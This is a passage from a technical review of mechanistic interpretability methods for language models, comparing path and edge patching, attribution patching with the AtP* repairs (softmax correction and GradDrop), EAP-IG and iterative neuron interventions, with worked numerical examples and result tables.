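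On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the method recovered 97.5 per cent of the nodes in the circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6 per cent of the edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits by a performance ratio (higher is better) and a distance from the full model (lower is better). These are results for the indirect-object task:

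| Method | GPT-2 small, ratio | GPT-2 small, distance | Qwen-2.5, ratio | Qwen-2.5, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Edge patching with source values | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| IPE, removing the path | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| IPE with source values | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

In GPT-2 small, the choice of replacement value mattered far more than whether paths were isolated. Using source values instead of removing the path tripled the ratio, and edge patching with source values did as well as IPE. In Qwen-2.5, both versions of IPE did poorly, and on multiple-choice questions they did much worse than edge patching. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few edges in a model with so many more layers.

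However, the benchmark requires a score for each edge rather than each path, so the researchers added up the scores of all the paths that use each edge. Adding them up discards the information about which edges belong together, which was the reason for isolating paths.

### Masking the inputs of a single neuron

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, stop the change even earlier, at the input of one MLP neuron. That input is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier neurons and attention layers, divided by the normalisation's denominator. The researchers rank the terms of the sum by how much each varies across tokens. They keep the highest-ranked terms at their actual values, replace the rest with their averages, and use the denominator stored from the unaltered run.

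Suppose three terms contribute 3.0, −0.6 and 0.2 on a certain token, for a total of 2.6, and the last two have averages of −0.3 and 0.1. Keeping the first term and replacing the other two with their averages gives 3.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.8, which is close to the real total.

The researchers did this for every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 5 per cent of the inputs kept, the masked sum still distinguished well between tokens on which a neuron was clearly active and those on which it wasn't. In most layers, it ranked an active token above an inactive one with a probability of more than 0.9. Five per cent is still a lot of inputs, about 2,150 of the roughly 43,000 for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small.

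The experiment shows that a small share of a neuron's direct inputs is enough to predict when the neuron is active. It doesn't show that a small circuit computes the neuron's value from the prompt, because the kept inputs have their values from the full run, where they depended on all of their own inputs. It also doesn't show any effect on the model's output, because the masked value never goes back into the model. The prediction could be accurate even if no later component used the neuron.

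In a separate test, Knittel and Pfister applied the masks to the neurons of all layers at once and let the errors spread. Moderate masking hardly changed perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. As fewer inputs were kept, choosing them separately for each neuron stopped working better than using a general ranking. This happened between 10 and 5 per cent of inputs kept in GPT-2 small and medium, at around 15 per cent in the two larger GPT-2 models, and between 25 and 15 per cent in Qwen. The 5 per cent of connections that predict single neurons well are therefore less adequate when the whole model runs on them.

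This second test measures the effect on the output, but for all the neurons together and averaged over ordinary text. To find the effect of one neuron's missing inputs, a researcher would have to put its masked activation into a run and recompute everything after it.

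## Gradient estimates when direct and indirect effects cancel

Putting every neuron's masked activation back into a run would take a separate forward pass for each neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Their paper, *AtP\**, tests attribution patching, a method that needs much less computation and that co-author Neel Nanda proposed in 2022. It estimates the effects of all these patches at once from the gradient of the output measure. Whether the estimates approximate splicing or recomputing depends on which paths the researcher includes when computing the gradient.

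### One backward pass for every component

The gradient gives the slope of the output measure with respect to each entry of an activation. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change that the patch would make:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) · gradient in the base run.

The dot denotes a dot product. Attribution patching uses one forward pass on the source prompt, and one forward and one backward pass on the base prompt. These three passes are enough to score every component because the method treats the rest of the network as linear instead of running it on each patched value. Direct logit attribution is a different method, despite the similar name.

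An ordinary backward pass includes every path from a component to the output, including those through later heads and MLPs, so attribution patching approximates recomputing. Treating the outputs of all later heads and MLPs as constants stops gradients from passing through them, and the score then approximates splicing.

In the first small example, the output is a + b, where b = max(0, 4 − a) and a starts at 3. The output's slope with respect to a is +1 directly and −1 through b. For a patch that sets a to 0, the ordinary gradient gives an effect of 0, which matches recomputing, and the blocked gradient gives −3, which matches splicing. For a patch that sets a to 5, the ordinary gradient still gives 0, but the total effect is +1 because b stops falling once it reaches zero.

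Blocking the gradient at every later component saves little compute because a full splice already requires little, so the approximation is useful mainly for total effects.

Gradient size alone is a less reliable guide because it ignores how far the activation moves. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compares gradient size with the causal importance of transformer components. The correlation is 0.72 when the task is reversing a sequence and 0.27 when it is sorting one, and it falls as low as −0.18 in individual training runs. These results suggest that raw gradients can be misleading, but they do not test attribution patching.

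### A small score from two large slopes

Suppose a patch changes a component's output by 1. The direct slope is +1.0, and the slope through later layers is −0.95, so the score is 0.05. A small relative error in either slope can erase this score or reverse its sign:

| Direct slope | Indirect slope | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.00 | −0.95 | none | +0.05 |
| +0.95 | −0.95 | direct slope 5% too weak | 0 |
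| +1.00 | −0.9975 | indirect slope 5% too strong | +0.0025 |
| +1.00 | −1.045 | indirect slope 10% too strong | −0.045 |

If the two slopes had the same sign, the score would be 1.95, and a 5 per cent error in the indirect slope would change it by only about 2.4 per cent.

The backward pass computes the slopes in the base run correctly, apart from rounding. The error arises because a patch makes a finite change, and the slope may vary across it. If the later layers respond less and less as the change grows, their average slope might be −0.80 instead of −0.95. The total effect would then be 0.20, four times the score.

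A better approximation can correct the gradient estimate from 0.05 to 0.20, but measuring the component's direct effect of 1.0 requires holding later layers fixed.

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter, ranking components by the size of their scores and then patching them exactly, starting with the largest. As with filters based on direct logit attribution, the main risk is missing a component because its score is wrongly close to zero, so they concentrate on these cases.

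### Saturated attention

They tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, patching either individual MLP neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads at each token position. They used noising patches and measured the negative log probability of the correct next token. One pair of prompts asked which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, another used an indirect-object sentence, and a third consisted of two unrelated texts. They also used 120 pairs of indirect-object sentences and 100 pairs that called for "a" or "an".

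They found two main causes of missed components, saturated attention and cancellation. In an attention head, the softmax turns scores into weights. When only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and 1. Suppose a position has a score of 6 and a weight of 0.998, and patching its key lowers the score to −2. The weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at a score of 6 is only about 0.0025, so a straight-line estimate over the 8-point change in score gives a drop of 0.02.

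The repair is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them:

estimated effect = (new attention weights − base weights) · gradient with respect to those weights.

Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

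Recomputing the softmax can hide a position's contribution when the same head compensates for its removal. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a form of this self-repair in which several positions with large attention weights contain similar information. If a patch removes one position's attention score, the softmax moves its weight mainly to the positions with the highest remaining scores. For example, suppose two positions have the same value vector and a weight of 0.5 each. Removing one gives the other a weight of 1, so the head's output stays the same, and the gradient with respect to either score is zero. Holding the other weight at 0.5 would halve the output, so splicing and recomputing can disagree even within a single head.

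Normalisation makes gradient estimates inaccurate when a patch replaces most of the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues show this with a network that only divides a vector by its length. If the base vector is (1, 0) and the source vector is (0, 1), the patched output is (0, 1). The gradient ignores any change along the base vector, so it predicts (1, 1), while holding the denominator at its base value gives the right answer. For a patch from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the gradient correctly predicts no change, but the fixed denominator wrongly predicts an increase of 0.1. Fixing the denominator in the backward pass should therefore help with whole-stream patches and mostly hurt with single heads or neurons, though they didn't test this in language models.

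### GradDrop

For cancellation, Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which blocks the gradient at one layer at a time:

1. Compute the gradient as usual, but treat the output of layer 1 as a constant at every token position.
2. Use this gradient to score every component.
3. Repeat this for each of the other layers.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of its scores and divide by the number of layers minus one.

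The divisor is one less than the number of layers because blocking a component's own layer always sets that component's score to zero. A component whose effect doesn't pass through any later layer therefore keeps its ordinary score, apart from the sign.

Suppose the component with slopes of +1.0 and −0.95 belongs to a ten-layer model, and a single later layer does all the compensating.

| Layer with its gradient blocked | Number of layers | Component's score |
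|---|---|---|
| The component's own | 1 | 0 |
| The compensating layer | 1 | +1.00 |
| Any other | 8 | +0.05 |

The absolute scores add up to 1.40, and dividing by 9 gives 0.156. If an error had reduced the ordinary score to zero, GradDrop would give 1.00/9, or 0.111, so the component could still be detected. This protection weakens with depth, and in a 41-layer model the same error would leave a GradDrop score of only 0.025.

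The extra computation is one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. The forward passes don't need repeating. Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP\*.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that the ordinary scores had missed most badly in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt. To check whether cancellation was responsible, the researchers divided the absolute direct effect of each neuron by its absolute total effect. For three of the neurons whose ranks improved, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well, because the direct effects were many times larger than the total effects, which include the response of later layers. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths. The median ratio among all neurons with a direct effect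 was 0.77, so cancellation as large as in the first two was unusual.

Averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the benefit, since a component whose effects cancel on one pair may have a clear score on another. The researchers therefore recommend the full method for single pairs, but for sets of prompts they recommend only the softmax repair for attention and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. On the indirect-object set, the scores agreed notably less well with exact denoising effects than with noising effects, and the researchers have no satisfactory explanation for this.

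No version is guaranteed to find every important component. To check for missed ones, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and recompute the rest. They estimate a component's effect by comparing subsets that contain it with subsets that don't, then calculate an upper bound on the effects that the scores might not reflect. Interactions between components can bias this estimate. If components interact only in pairs, the bias equals the component's summed interactions with all others, multiplied by the probability of including each component in a subset. They used probabilities of 1 and 3 per cent, which keeps the bias small unless the interactions are large.

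### A total effect or a mixture

Each backward pass in GradDrop estimates the effect of a recomputed patch with one layer held at its base-run output. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of these estimates. The average doesn't correspond to any single experiment, because it combines patches that hold different layers fixed and discards the signs of their effects. So it is useful for deciding what to patch, but it doesn't estimate the total effect.

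The difference matters most when cancellation is exact. If a component has slopes of +1 and −1 that hold over the whole patch, its total effect is zero, but GradDrop gives it 0.111 in the ten-layer example. GradDrop's score is too low for components that act through a long chain. If an effect of 1 has to pass through three later layers in turn, blocking any of them removes it. The score is 6/9, or 0.67, while a direct effect of the same size scores 1.

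Kramár and colleagues expect these distortions to be modest because most effects depend on only a few later layers. A score far above the ordinary one would require a lot of cancellation between paths, which GradDrop is meant to find.

They also suggest that GradDrop partly addresses the problem McGrath and colleagues raised, that total effects understate components for which later layers compensate. GradDrop helps only with the ranking. Exact patching with recomputing decides which components stay on the list, so a component with a large direct effect and almost no total effect would move up the list and then be removed. A researcher who wants to keep it has to measure direct effects separately. The individual scores would be more useful for this than their average, because the rise from 0.05 to 1.00 in the table shows which layer compensates.

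### Which paths an edge score includes

Edge attribution patching scores connections instead of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use it to choose the edges of a circuit. The score is

(sender's source output − sender's base output) · gradient at the receiver's input.

The gradient estimate for an edge includes the direct connection from sender to receiver and every route from the receiver to the output, but no route from the sender to the receiver through other components. It therefore estimates the effect of splicing up to the receiver and recomputing from there on, as in path patching to the Name Movers' queries.

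Scoring edges separates some effects that cancel in a component's score. The component in the numerical case has an edge of +1.0 to the output and an edge of −0.95 to the compensating layer, both easy to see. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of their recommended edge method for this reason. But even an important edge can have a score close to zero if the direct and indirect slopes of the component receiving it nearly cancel.

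Syed and colleagues compared edge scores with exact edge patches in the four-layer attention-only model that fills in argument names. The scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which the researchers interpret as an overestimate by a factor of about two. That interpretation is uncertain because noise in the scores would also flatten the line. There is stronger evidence of overestimation for the outlying edges. When the researchers moved these gradually from their base values to their source values, the output measure levelled off, so extending the initial slope overestimated the final effect.

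The gradient estimate is zero for every patch if the output measure is the KL divergence from the base run's output. The divergence is zero in the base run and can't be negative, so the base run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. Exact patches can still change the divergence, which is why ACDC can use this measure.

### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, try to avoid flat gradients by averaging the gradient over the base prompt and four blends of the two prompts' token embeddings. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), includes the same paths as an ordinary edge score. It also works with KL divergence, because a blended input doesn't exactly reproduce the base run's output.

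Averaging the five gradients doesn't remove the cancellation, because each one is computed through all the layers after the receiver. If the two slopes are +1.0 and −0.95 at every input, each gradient is 0.05, and so is their average.

More steps don't make the result converge on an exact edge patch either, because an edge patch changes one connection while the rest of the input stays the same, and blending changes everything at once. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Patching the first activation's edge lowers the output by 1, and the ordinary edge score is also −1. Along the blended inputs, the second activation is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the average slope is 0.6 and the score is −0.6. With many more steps, the score would approach −0.5.

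In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated with the exact effects at above 0.8 on all six tasks, more strongly than ordinary edge scores did. However, their errors weren't consistently smaller, and their ranking of all edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. EAP-IG identified more of the most important edges only when the comparison covered about the top 50.

Those edges matter a lot when a researcher builds a circuit. On subject–verb agreement, circuits built from ordinary scores reproduced none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP was scored too low. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On the indirect-object task, measured by logit difference, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while those from exact edge patches soon passed 80 per cent.

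### Interactions that single scores miss

Another approach changes the gradient itself. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) replace the usual slopes with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to its inputs. They cite a 2025 study by Jafari and others of a method called RelP, which found that gradients of this kind estimated patching effects better than ordinary ones. One of the rules treats the normalisation denominator as fixed, so these gradients also leave out any repair by normalisation.

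Ernst and colleagues wanted to make a model perform a task by changing a few neurons, which they define as single entries of the attention heads' outputs at the last position. They added to each neuron the average difference between its activation on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. For English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, they used the modified gradient to find the 16 neurons with the highest expected effect on the correct token's logit. Some of these neurons lowered the logit when changed one at a time.

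Pairs of neurons from different layers also interacted, and the best result came from changing the two by different amounts. First-order scores can't predict interactions because they treat the effect of changing two neurons as the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose the output is a + b − ab, with both activations at 0 in the base run. Each has a slope of 1, so the predicted effect of setting both to 1 is 2, but the actual effect is 1. Adding the exact effects of patching a and b separately also gives 2, so the error comes from scoring them one at a time.

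The method therefore recalculates the gradient after each adjustment and updates which neurons it changes and by how much. The table gives average accuracy on prompts without worked examples after changing 64 neurons. The answer appears in the prompt in extractive tasks but not in abstractive ones.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary gradient, one step | Modified gradient, one step | Modified gradient, repeated |
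|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive, Llama 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Abstractive, Qwen 3 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Abstractive, Gemma 3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Extractive, Llama 3.2 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Extractive, Qwen 3 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Extractive, Gemma 3 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Repeating the calculation improved accuracy in every row. Ernst and colleagues say that the modified gradient also helped consistently, but with 64 neurons and a single step it lowered accuracy in three of the six rows. Interactions can't account for all of the gain from repetition. The repeated method sets a separate strength for each neuron, while the one-step versions scale all the changes together, so the repeated method can also correct for a single neuron's nonlinear effect. Accuracy after a joint change measures how well the chosen set of neurons works, not how closely any neuron's score matches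 an exact patch.
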